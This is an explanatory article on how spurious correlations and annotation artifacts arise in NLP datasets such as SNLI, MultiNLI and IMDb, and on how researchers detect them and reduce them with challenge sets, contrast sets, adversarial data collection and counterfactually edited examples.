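# Using human feedback and adversarial data collection to reduce spurious correlations in NLP models

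## Why ordinary labels leave spurious correlations in place

Most natural language processing (NLP) systems learn a task from texts that people have paired with the correct answers, called labels. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. The model learns to use anything in the text that helps predict the label, including things that have no bearing on the task. When Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews, it learned to treat the word "spielberg" as a strong sign of praise. Steven Spielberg's films do tend to get good reviews, so his name predicts the label even though it doesn't make a sentence favourable.

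A link like this one, which holds in the training data but not because of what the task asks, is a spurious correlation. A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned from such a link. Unlike a spurious feature, a robust feature keeps the same relation to the label when the data change; "enjoyable" is close to being one. Researchers have tried to get rid of shortcuts by asking people for more than labels, because labels alone leave out relevant information.

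### Three tasks and two kinds of accuracy

Most of the experiments concern one of three tasks. In sentiment classification, the model classifies a text, usually a review, as favourable or unfavourable. In natural language inference (NLI), it reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". In the form of question answering relevant here, the model selects the words in a passage that answer a question.

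Researchers ran most of the controlled experiments between 2019 and 2022, when the usual method was fine-tuning. They took a model such as Google's BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which had already learned to fill in missing words in a lot of ordinary text, and trained it further on labelled examples of a single task. Today's large language models can often do the same tasks from a written instruction alone.

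Researchers normally test a model on a random part of the labelled data that they have set aside. The model's score on this part is its in-distribution accuracy, and its score on data from a different source or process is its out-of-distribution accuracy. The two can differ substantially. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 IMDb film reviews. It labelled 87.8% of held-out IMDb reviews correctly, but only 79.9% of Yelp reviews, which cover restaurants and other businesses. Spurious correlations may not explain the whole gap, since the two sites' reviewers also use different vocabulary.

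In-distribution accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on spurious correlations. Wang and Culotta point out that a random split puts the same correlations in the training and test sets, so relying on "spielberg" doesn't hurt a model's test accuracy. Deleting the word from the model could even lower that accuracy.

### Where the labels come from

Data sets often get their labels without anyone judging the text. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) built the standard IMDb collection from star ratings that reviewers had already given. According to the data set's description on Hugging Face, a review is negative if its score is 4 or less out of 10 and positive if it is 7 or more, and the training and test sets exclude the scores in between. Reviewers rated the film without marking which of their words expressed their opinion of it, and linear classifiers trained on such reviews gave "horror"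 one of the most negative weights and "romance" one of the most positive, though both words only name a genre.

A model can learn from almost perfectly labelled text and still put more weight on "seagal" (the action-film actor Steven Seagal) than on "failure", as Wang and Culotta's film classifier did. They also worked with reviews of Kindle products, which they split into single sentences. Each sentence got the rating of the whole review, yet 484 of the 500 they checked by hand had the right label.

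In NLI, the labels helped create the correlations because workers wrote sentences to fit them. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowd workers (people paid per small online task) the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker wrote three new captions, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four other workers independently chose a label, and the majority label matched the original worker's label 91% of the time. This check can find wrong labels but not writing habits, because a sentence written out of habit can still have a correct label.

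Habits there were. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there should be little to go on, and always guessing the commonest label gives 34.3% on SNLI. The classifier reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI (or MNLI), a later corpus that covers more genres, it reached 53.9% against 35.4%. Gururangan and colleagues named the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts: spurious correlations that come from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the data. They traced them to ways of working fast:

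- To contradict a caption, workers negated it ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing") or put its subject to sleep, since a sleeping person is doing nothing else.
- To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, a cause or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". Neutral hypotheses are therefore longer, and make up half of all those with at least 12 words or punctuation marks.
- To write an entailed one, they swapped "dog" for "animal", dropped exact numbers or simply deleted words. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses every word also occurs in the premise, against 0.2% of the others.

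No single habit dominates in SNLI. Each of the five words most closely tied to contradiction appears in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so banning a few words would not have helped much. The instructions to workers may have caused some of the habits. Their example used "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption for "Two dogs are running through a field" and added "to catch a stick" in the possible one. Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers, which is plausible, but nobody tested it by repeating the collection with a different example.

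*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural network that saw only the hypotheses of ten NLI data sets. On six of them, it did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI (about 55% against 35%), the two sets for which people had written the hypotheses. In the SNLI data examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. On three of the five sets where people had only judged existing pairs, the network did no better than guessing the most common label. But hypotheses written for a data set are not the only source of such cues. The network scored 86.6% against 65.4% on one automatically built set, apparently because it had learned which things can be sentient, such as experts but not campaigns. This is knowledge about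 the world, so it is harder to call it a fault.

Crowd workers also produce question answering data. For *SQuAD* (2016), workers read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The designers disabled copy and paste and asked workers to write questions in their own words, so that the questions wouldn't merely repeat the passage.

Removing spurious correlations from a finished dataset is difficult because no individual example causes them. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the examples that their classifier got right. But deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would create a new artifact, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. Deletion would also remove examples of real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

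### What makes a correlation spurious

Statistically, "enjoyable" and "spielberg" are the same kind of feature, because each raises the probability of a positive label. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) argued that the standard tools of statistical learning do not distinguish spurious associations from genuine ones. They took a distinction from the study of causality instead, under which an association is spurious if changing the feature would not change the correct label. A favourable sentence stays favourable if Spielberg's name is replaced with another director's, but not if "enjoyable" is replaced with "tedious".

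If the feature does not affect the label, something else must link the two. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as a further factor that is informative about both in the training data. Causal researchers call such a common cause a confounder. In SNLI, the confounder is the worker's assignment. Asking for a false caption fixes the label and also prompts workers to write "nobody", and the correlation is absent from text that people write under more natural conditions.

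Applying the definition requires knowing what the label would have been had the text been different. A training set lacks this information because it contains only the texts that somebody wrote. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that frequencies are a poor substitute. Suppose the grammar produces praise of pizza and complaints about sushi with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and complaints about pizza and praise of sushi with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. With $\alpha = 0.6$, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, yet exchanging pizza for sushi never changes a sentence's sentiment.

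A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. For example, a dataset might contain four equally common sentences: the food "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing" (positive), and the food "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious" (negative). "Isn't" and "delicious" each occur in half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, so neither word alone predicts the label, but changing either one flips it. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can tell which correlations are spurious without knowledge of the task, which has to come from outside the data.

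Negation words also show the limits of the simple causal definition. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in a text that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in a text that has neither. A director's name scores low on both, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, "will not grow" contradicts the premise that a sum of money grows over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. The word therefore matters, and only the rule that negation *by itself* means contradiction is spurious. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability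 of sufficiency, and acknowledge that this makes nearly every feature of language spurious to some degree. The distinction still matters in practice, because a model should ignore directors' names but must take "not" into account.

### A worked example

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small mathematical model to show how training mixes up the two sorts of feature. (They go on to add edited examples to it; here there are none.) The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each example has robust features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$, which follow normal distributions centred on a value that depends on the label:

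$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I)$$

The only difference is that the relation between $x_r$ and $y$ stays fixed, while the relation between $x_s$ and $y$ may change at test time. A linear model predicts $y$ as $w^T x$, and least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error. With unlimited data these are

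$$\hat{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \mu = [\mu_r, \mu_s]$$

whereas a model that ignored the spurious features would have weights $[\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\ 0]$, where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of $x_r$.

Now take one feature of each sort, with class means of $+1$ and $-1$ and a variance of 1 within each class. Over the whole data set each feature has variance 2: 1 from the noise, and 1 from the distance between the two class means. The covariance between the features is 1, because both follow the label, and so is the covariance of each with the label. Least squares therefore has to solve

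$$2w_r + w_s = 1, \qquad w_r + 2w_s = 1$$

which gives $w_r = w_s = 1/3$. The spurious feature gets exactly as much weight as the robust one.

The prediction is then the sign of $x_r + x_s$. For a positive example this sum has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the spurious relation reverses, the two means cancel and accuracy falls to 0.5. A model that uses only the robust feature has accuracy $\Phi(1) \approx 0.841$ regardless of how the spurious feature behaves.

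| Weights $(w_r, w_s)$ | Same relation as in training | Spurious feature becomes pure noise | Spurious relation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (1/3, 1/3) | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Robust feature only (1/2, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On data like the training data, using the shortcut raises accuracy by eight percentage points and lowers the average squared error from 1/2 to 1/3. Anyone who chose between the two models by in-distribution accuracy would therefore wrongly choose the one that uses the shortcut. A stronger spurious feature makes the problem worse. If its class means are $+2$ and $-2$, it gets twice the weight of the robust feature, and accuracy rises to 98.7% but falls to 9% when the spurious correlation reverses.

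More data of the same kind would not change this result, because the calculation already assumes an infinite amount. The problem is also not specific to least squares. Swapping the names $x_r$ and $x_s$ leaves the training distribution unchanged, so no method that learns only from these samples can determine which feature to rely on.

How far this result carries over to real models depends a good deal on Joshi and He's assumption that the label gives rise to the text, as when a worker writes a sentence to fit an assigned label. Kaushik and colleagues' *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* also analyses the opposite case, where the text determines the label. In that case, least squares gives the spurious feature no weight if the model observes the robust feature without error. Measurement error shifts some weight to the spurious feature. With every coefficient and variance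 in the paper's equations set to 1, the robust feature's weight falls from 1 to 3/5 and the spurious feature's weight rises from 0 to 1/5. Words on a page have no measurement error, but Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect grasp of their meaning has a similar effect. They call the analysis speculative, but if it is right, better models should rely less on spurious features, even with the same labels.

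Recent results partly fit that picture. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a model uses a correlation in the data by removing the correlated feature from an example and checking whether the prediction changes. Of ten features correlated with labels in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and the better-trained RoBERTa on six. In sentiment data, the paper found correlations but no model that exploited them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on new NLI items. With the nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on items in MultiNLI's style and only 37–57% on items written to avoid its cues, so the old artifacts can still help them. But they scored 93–98% on intact items without the cues. The new items were easy and mostly had a single annotator, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still,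 these models clearly do not need the cues, which was much less clear for the classifiers of 2018.

### What people can add to a label

The missing information is which features ought to matter, and people can supply it in five main ways:

- They can edit an example until its label changes, and alter nothing else. This yields counterfactually augmented data: pairs of nearly identical texts with different labels, in which the difference points to what decides the label.
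- They can write examples that a model, shown to them live, answers wrongly. Such adversarial data collection, the method behind *Adversarial NLI* (2019), adds cases in which the model's current shortcuts fail.
- They can label examples that the model has selected, which is active learning. Each label says no more than before, but more of them can go to informative texts, such as a hostile review of a Spielberg film.
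- They can mark the words or features that should, or should not, affect the label. This feature feedback states outright what the other methods leave the model to infer.
- They can compare two answers and say which is better. Comparisons cover tasks that have no single correct label, and developers use them to train a reward model, which scores answers and so guides the training of another model. A comparison gives no reasons either, and Ravuru and Srivastava found spurious correlations in preference data as well.

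## Finding the shortcuts and setting the tests

All five kinds of help take annotators' time, so it makes sense to first find out which shortcuts a data set encourages and decide which tests a remedy must pass. Much of this requires only a computer and the existing labels, though some of the better tests take experts days to write.

### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is an ordinary classifier trained without some part of the input that the task should require. The hypothesis-only classifiers that exposed the artifacts in SNLI are examples. In question answering, the baseline can leave out the question or the passage. According to the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), Kaushik and Lipton beat the best reading-comprehension models on several data sets with such baselines.

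Gururangan and colleagues also used their hypothesis-only baseline to split the test sets, calling the examples it got right "easy" and the others "hard". They then tested three strong NLI models of the time on both groups. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That may be too strong, because a model that used only the baseline's cues would have repeated its mistakes and scored close to zero on the hard examples.

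A successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a model trained on the full input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a partial-input baseline labelled correctly and edited the context until the correct label changed. RoBERTa, trained on the full input, still used the context, even against a strong cue in the rest of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) examined the same issue with more tasks and data sets, and with models that learn from a few examples in the prompt. Some of the models relied on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

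A baseline's failure doesn't prove that the data are clean either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng and colleagues (2019) added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis in SNLI examples, choosing the pairs so that only the combination gave away the label. A classifier that sees both sentences can use this cue to label every example perfectly without any inference, but a baseline that sees only one can't use it to do better than chance.

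Researchers still use the method on some current benchmarks, which ask a model to find the step at which an AI agent's failed run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position in the run, on 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. In τ-bench, which includes simulated airline tasks, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. Where few failures have such a step, the labelled step is almost always the point at which the agent gave up, so a rule that always chooses the last step is almost always right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) adds a check on whether a model that judges such runs follows a cue. The check moves the cue within the run, leaves the error where it is, and tests whether the model's answer changes.

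### Counting words

A partial-input baseline doesn't identify the cues. For that, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a standard statistical test for each word and label:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word carried no information. SNLI has three equally common labels, so $p_0 = 1/3$. Suppose that a word occurs in 400 hypotheses, 200 of which are contradictions. Then

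$$z = \frac{0.5 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667/400}} \approx \frac{0.1667}{0.0236} \approx 7.1$$

so the share of contradictions is about seven standard errors above what chance would produce. The bar has to be high because SNLI's vocabulary has about 28,000 words. At the usual 1% significance level, some 280 of them would look suspicious by luck alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided the 1% by 28,000, which requires a $z$ of about 5.

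| Occurrences of the word | Contradictions among them | Share | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 7.1 |
| 40,000 | 14,000 | 35% | 7.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues had instead ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of $\hat{p}$ to the label's overall share. Before smoothing, that measure gives the first two words in the table the same value and the third a value near zero. The $z$-statistic also picks out very common words that lean only slightly toward a label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest values for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. But a high $z$ is evidence that a link exists, not that it is strong. Estimating how much a shortcut could help a model also requires $\hat{p}$ and $n$.

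Even so, the slight links seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words in place of sentences. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with the 50 words that had the highest $z$ for that label than with the 50 that had the lowest. On RTE, an NLI data set about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the experiment measures how far a word alone tilts the model toward a label and is only weak evidence of how the model treats that word in a real sentence.

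They also used a simple model of annotators' habits to explain why large data sets have more detectable artifacts than small ones. In the model, there are two labels, and annotators discard a fraction $r$ of the examples that combine a certain word with the first label. The second label's share of the word's remaining examples is then $1/(2-r)$, or two thirds when $r$ is one half. Collecting more examples from the same annotators leaves this share unchanged, but $z$ grows with the square root of $n$.

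### Should any single word predict the label?

The test counts every deviation from $p_0$ as a fault. Gardner and colleagues defend this with the strong claim that no single word in a language understanding task should carry information about the label. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. "Amazing" does predict praise in film reviews, but it can also occur in sarcasm or after a negation, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how reviewers happen to use words, and exploiting it is not evidence that a model understands the review.

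But real language almost never meets the condition, even when nobody's habits have distorted the sample. In Eisenstein's restaurant example, "delicious" was uninformative only because it appeared exactly as often in complaints as in praise, which isn't true of real reviews. Gardner and colleagues themselves found a strong link that is legitimate. Their second data set was about whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, as in eating spaghetti "with forks" or "with meatballs". After "have", a phrase that begins with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun, and they accept that this is a fact of grammar and not an artifact.

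Making a data set satisfy the condition wouldn't remove every shortcut either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a four-phrase training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words as well would only move the problem to longer combinations, and balancing every combination would leave a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some of these correlations are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so.

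Much of this disagreement is about what a data set is for. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful to someone who just wants accurate sentiment labels, and object to it only as a measure of understanding. For someone planning an annotation project, the $z$-statistic is best used to draw up a shortlist of words, which a person then sorts into spurious and genuine ones. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) instead filter training data by $z$-statistics automatically in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Sorting by hand is quick for words like "spielberg", and Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on as many as 96% of the words they sorted. It is harder for "not", which affects the label but doesn't determine it on its own.

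### Having a language model propose patterns

Word counts miss every pattern that isn't a word, such as a long hypothesis or a large overlap between the two sentences. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for such patterns automatically. On MultiNLI it worked as follows:

1. A language model read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of Python code that is true or false of any example.
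2. The system repaired or discarded faulty code and merged duplicates, which left 172 patterns.
3. It tested each pattern for a link with a label on one part of the data and tested the survivors again on another part. From those that passed both times it kept the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.
4. It looked at examples in which a pattern was present but the correct label was a different one from the label linked to it. If the classifier predicted the linked label unusually often there, the pattern went on to the last step. All ten did.
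5. GPT-4o edited examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The Python code confirmed the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. The system then measured how far the classifier's probability for the linked label fell.

For the nine patterns that BERT relied on, the average fall ranged from 6.7 to 15.0 points. The three largest word-overlap effects were all on entailment, and negation in the hypothesis accounted for 7.9 points on contradiction. Three of the contradiction patterns that misled BERT did not affect RoBERTa, a difference that counting patterns in the data could not have revealed.

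The tenth pattern, a word like "always" or "every" in the premise with one like "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest statistical link of all. The test did not find that either model relied on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong link in the data need not affect a model. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns the test did detect, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to show reliance on it.

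The edits are the weakest part of the method. An audit of 100 accepted edits found that the label was still correct in 94, but an edit can't hold everything else fixed. Removing an overlap of more than two words, for instance, may mean rewriting most of a short sentence. When several patterns occurred in one example, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit.

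On sentiment, none of the 13 patterns UNMASK could test affected BERT, but this result is also less reassuring than it looks. The patterns it had selected were all groups of opinion words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None included a director's name or film genre, so the result doesn't rule out that BERT relies on words like "spielberg" or "horror". UNMASK can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can express in code, and the paper lists topic and style among the things it can't detect.

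### Challenge sets

To show that a remedy worked, a test has to include cases where the shortcut and the task give different answers. A challenge set consists of such cases for a known shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the best-known one, HANS, to catch three faulty rules for NLI:

- A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. (It doesn't: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".)
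- A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".)
- A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".)

Training on MultiNLI encourages models to learn these rules. Its training set has 2,158 examples that support the first rule and 261 that contradict it, and in 133 of the 261 the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle those 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four almost always predicted entailment, so their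 accuracy was nearly perfect on the half of HANS where the rules work and mostly below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%.

A low score shows that something is wrong, but how low it is can be misleading. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. If word overlap alone caused the low scores, a model should do about equally badly on both.

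| Accuracy | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MultiNLI with high overlap, entailed | MultiNLI with high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

The models did far better on the MultiNLI examples. Many HANS sentences also require understanding the passive voice or words like "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so a HANS score reflects both the shortcut and unfamiliar grammar. A high score doesn't prove much once a remedy has targeted HANS, because a model that has learned the templates may still use other shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found that training on HANS-like examples reduced the failures.

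Stress tests work on the same principle but alter existing examples automatically. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used a collection that Naik and colleagues made from MultiNLI in 2018. It covers antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, length and spelling errors. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This doesn't change the correct label, so a model that switches to "contradiction" has presumably reacted to the negation. The original examples provide a comparison that HANS lacks. But nobody writes sentences like these, and a model may get them wrong because they are odd.

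### Contrast sets

Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. To make one, experts in the field edit real test examples by hand, usually so that the correct label changes. The sentences stay natural, and a model has to respond to the small difference that matters. Huang and colleagues report that most of the data sets took one to three minutes per edited example, or 17 to 50 hours of expert time for 1,000 examples.

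Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, consider contrast sets a promising compromise because experts can fill gaps crowd workers left. But they warn that experts tend to test what their field already studies. A contrast set is therefore good at exposing failures its writers thought of, but it doesn't measure how common those failures are in ordinary text.

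A contrast set can have artifacts too. Gardner and colleagues computed $z$-statistics for the edited versions of two data sets. Most of the original artifacts had disappeared from the edited yes/no questions, but the edited IMDb reviews showed no visible improvement because every edit had reversed the label. If 70% of the reviews that contain "horror" are negative, and every edit reverses the label but keeps the word, then 70% of the edited reviews with that word are positive, and the word is as informative as before. They suggest changing the label in about half of the edits. Another option is to score the originals and the edits together, so that the two imbalances cancel.

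### Worst-group accuracy and data from elsewhere

Average accuracy can hide a serious failure on a small group of examples. If 2% of the test examples are negative reviews of Spielberg films, and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points. Wang and Culotta therefore report accuracy separately for examples where a spurious word is likely to mislead the classifier, such as negative sentences with "spielberg" and positive ones with "seagal".

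Worst-group accuracy extends this idea. It is a model's lowest accuracy on any group when the test set is divided into groups. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, also records mentions of eight identity groups, which gives 16 combinations of identity and label. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, an ordinary BERT classifier was right on 92.6% of all comments but on only 59.0% of those in the worst combination. RoBERTa had relied on fewer shortcuts in NLI, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was slightly lower than BERT's, at 55.7%.

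This measure uses real text and captures harm to people that an average can hide. But it depends entirely on how the groups are chosen, and a shortcut that cuts across them can go unnoticed. Scores for small groups are also noisy, and taking the lowest of 16 scores adds to the noise.

Out-of-distribution tests don't require a list of shortcuts. For example, a model can be trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten different sources of text. Better accuracy on MultiNLI is direct evidence that the model handles new material better, which is usually what its users want. It doesn't show why the model improved, since the gain may come from a wider vocabulary rather than less reliance on shortcuts. The new data can also contain the same artifacts as the old. Negation predicts contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so a model can use that shortcut on both without losing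 accuracy. A remedy for an NLI artifact therefore needs to be tested on at least one challenge set as well as on new sources.

All these tests must be large enough to detect the expected gain. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but that distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

### Equal size and equal cost

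Almost any sensible addition of labelled data improves a model somewhat, so a remedy that adds examples must improve it more than the same number of ordinary examples would. Huang and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 SNLI examples, those examples plus people's edits of them (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The third set let them separate the effect of editing from the effect of having five times as many examples. They drew the ordinary set five times and trained 20 models on each set, because scores can vary by chance from run to run.

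Comparing datasets of equal size can still be unfair, because examples differ in how much a model can learn from them and in how much they cost. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. Edits naturally add less variety because they change as little as possible, which puts them at a disadvantage when the number of examples is fixed. Their relative cost depends on how long they take. Bowman and Dahl put the minimum time for writing a new NLI example at one minute and for labelling an existing one at 45 seconds. If an edit took three minutes, the money for 1,000 edits would buy 3,000 new examples; if it took 30 seconds, it would buy 500. The better remedy at equal size could therefore be the worse one at equal cost.

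The cost of a collection method should include checking its examples. Bowman and Dahl calculate that, at 15 dollars an hour, 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars, nearly all of it for the labels. A method whose examples need more checking is correspondingly more expensive, however quickly people write them. For most purposes, it is better to compare methods at equal cost than at equal dataset size, because projects work within a budget. Comparing datasets of equal size is still useful for finding out whether one method's examples are better.

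### Test sets built to fool one model

By 2021, models had matched or passed human scores on most standard benchmarks while still failing simple tests. One response was to build new test sets from examples that a particular model, called the adversary, gets wrong. People write these examples, or a program filters them from an existing collection. These test sets are reliably difficult, but Bowman and Dahl argue that difficulty isn't enough, because a new model can top the ranking by making either fewer errors than the adversary or just different ones. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, then on a test set made up of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better. Such a test set also leaves out skills the adversary has already mastered, so it can't show whether a new model has lost them.

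In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of adversary affects a filtered test set. They used AFLite, which trains many weak classifiers on the adversary model's internal representations of the examples and removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right. They filtered four test sets with each of 18 models as the adversary, then ran all 18 models on every filtered set. Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80–90% on MultiNLI before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models changed with the adversary, and almost every model fell several places when the adversary was based on the same pretrained model. The filter also tended to keep examples on which human annotators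 had disagreed.

Some of the instability in the rankings was to be expected, because a few examples can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. On the two commonsense test sets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Close scores are a weaker explanation for the drop in models' scores on examples collected against related models.

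There is less evidence on examples that people write. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, workers wrote examples to fool RoBERTa-large. When Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on those rounds, most scored around chance, while RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it. This fits the argument, but only two of the models they tested had served as adversaries in such collections, and they draw no firm conclusion. They recommend testing many different models and never judging a test set's difficulty by the adversary's score. Bowman and Dahl would keep ordinary test sets as the main measure, with better examples and labels, and add occasional contests in which people try to fool every competing system.

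The same bias can make a remedy look more effective than it is. If people wrote the test examples to fool the ordinary model, a version trained on different data may score higher just because it makes different mistakes. Retraining the ordinary model doesn't solve this, since Phang and colleagues saw the drop even in models they had trained separately from the adversaries. The comparison is fairer when researchers train both versions from a pretrained model that wasn't used to collect the test examples.

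## Asking people to edit examples until the label changes

Suppose someone turns a favourable review of a horror film into a hostile one by changing six words. Those words evidently mattered to the review's sentiment, while the word "horror", which appears in both versions, didn't determine it. Counterfactually augmented data consist of many such pairs of original and edited texts. Kaushik and colleagues proposed the method for NLP and tried it on IMDb film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, paying crowd workers to edit the texts instead of labelling them.

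### The editing protocol

The workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to live in the United States, have completed at least 500 tasks and have an approval rate above 97%. For the film reviews, the procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers left out the longest 20% of the reviews in IMDb's training half, to keep the editing manageable. From the remaining 20,000 they drew 2,500, half of them positive and half negative.
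2. Two workers received each review together with the opposite label. They had to edit the text so that the new label fitted, keep it coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily.
3. Over four weeks, the researchers read every edited review. They rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed.
4. Sixty reviews ended up without an acceptable edit. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked one edit at random. They used 1,707 of the pairs for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing.

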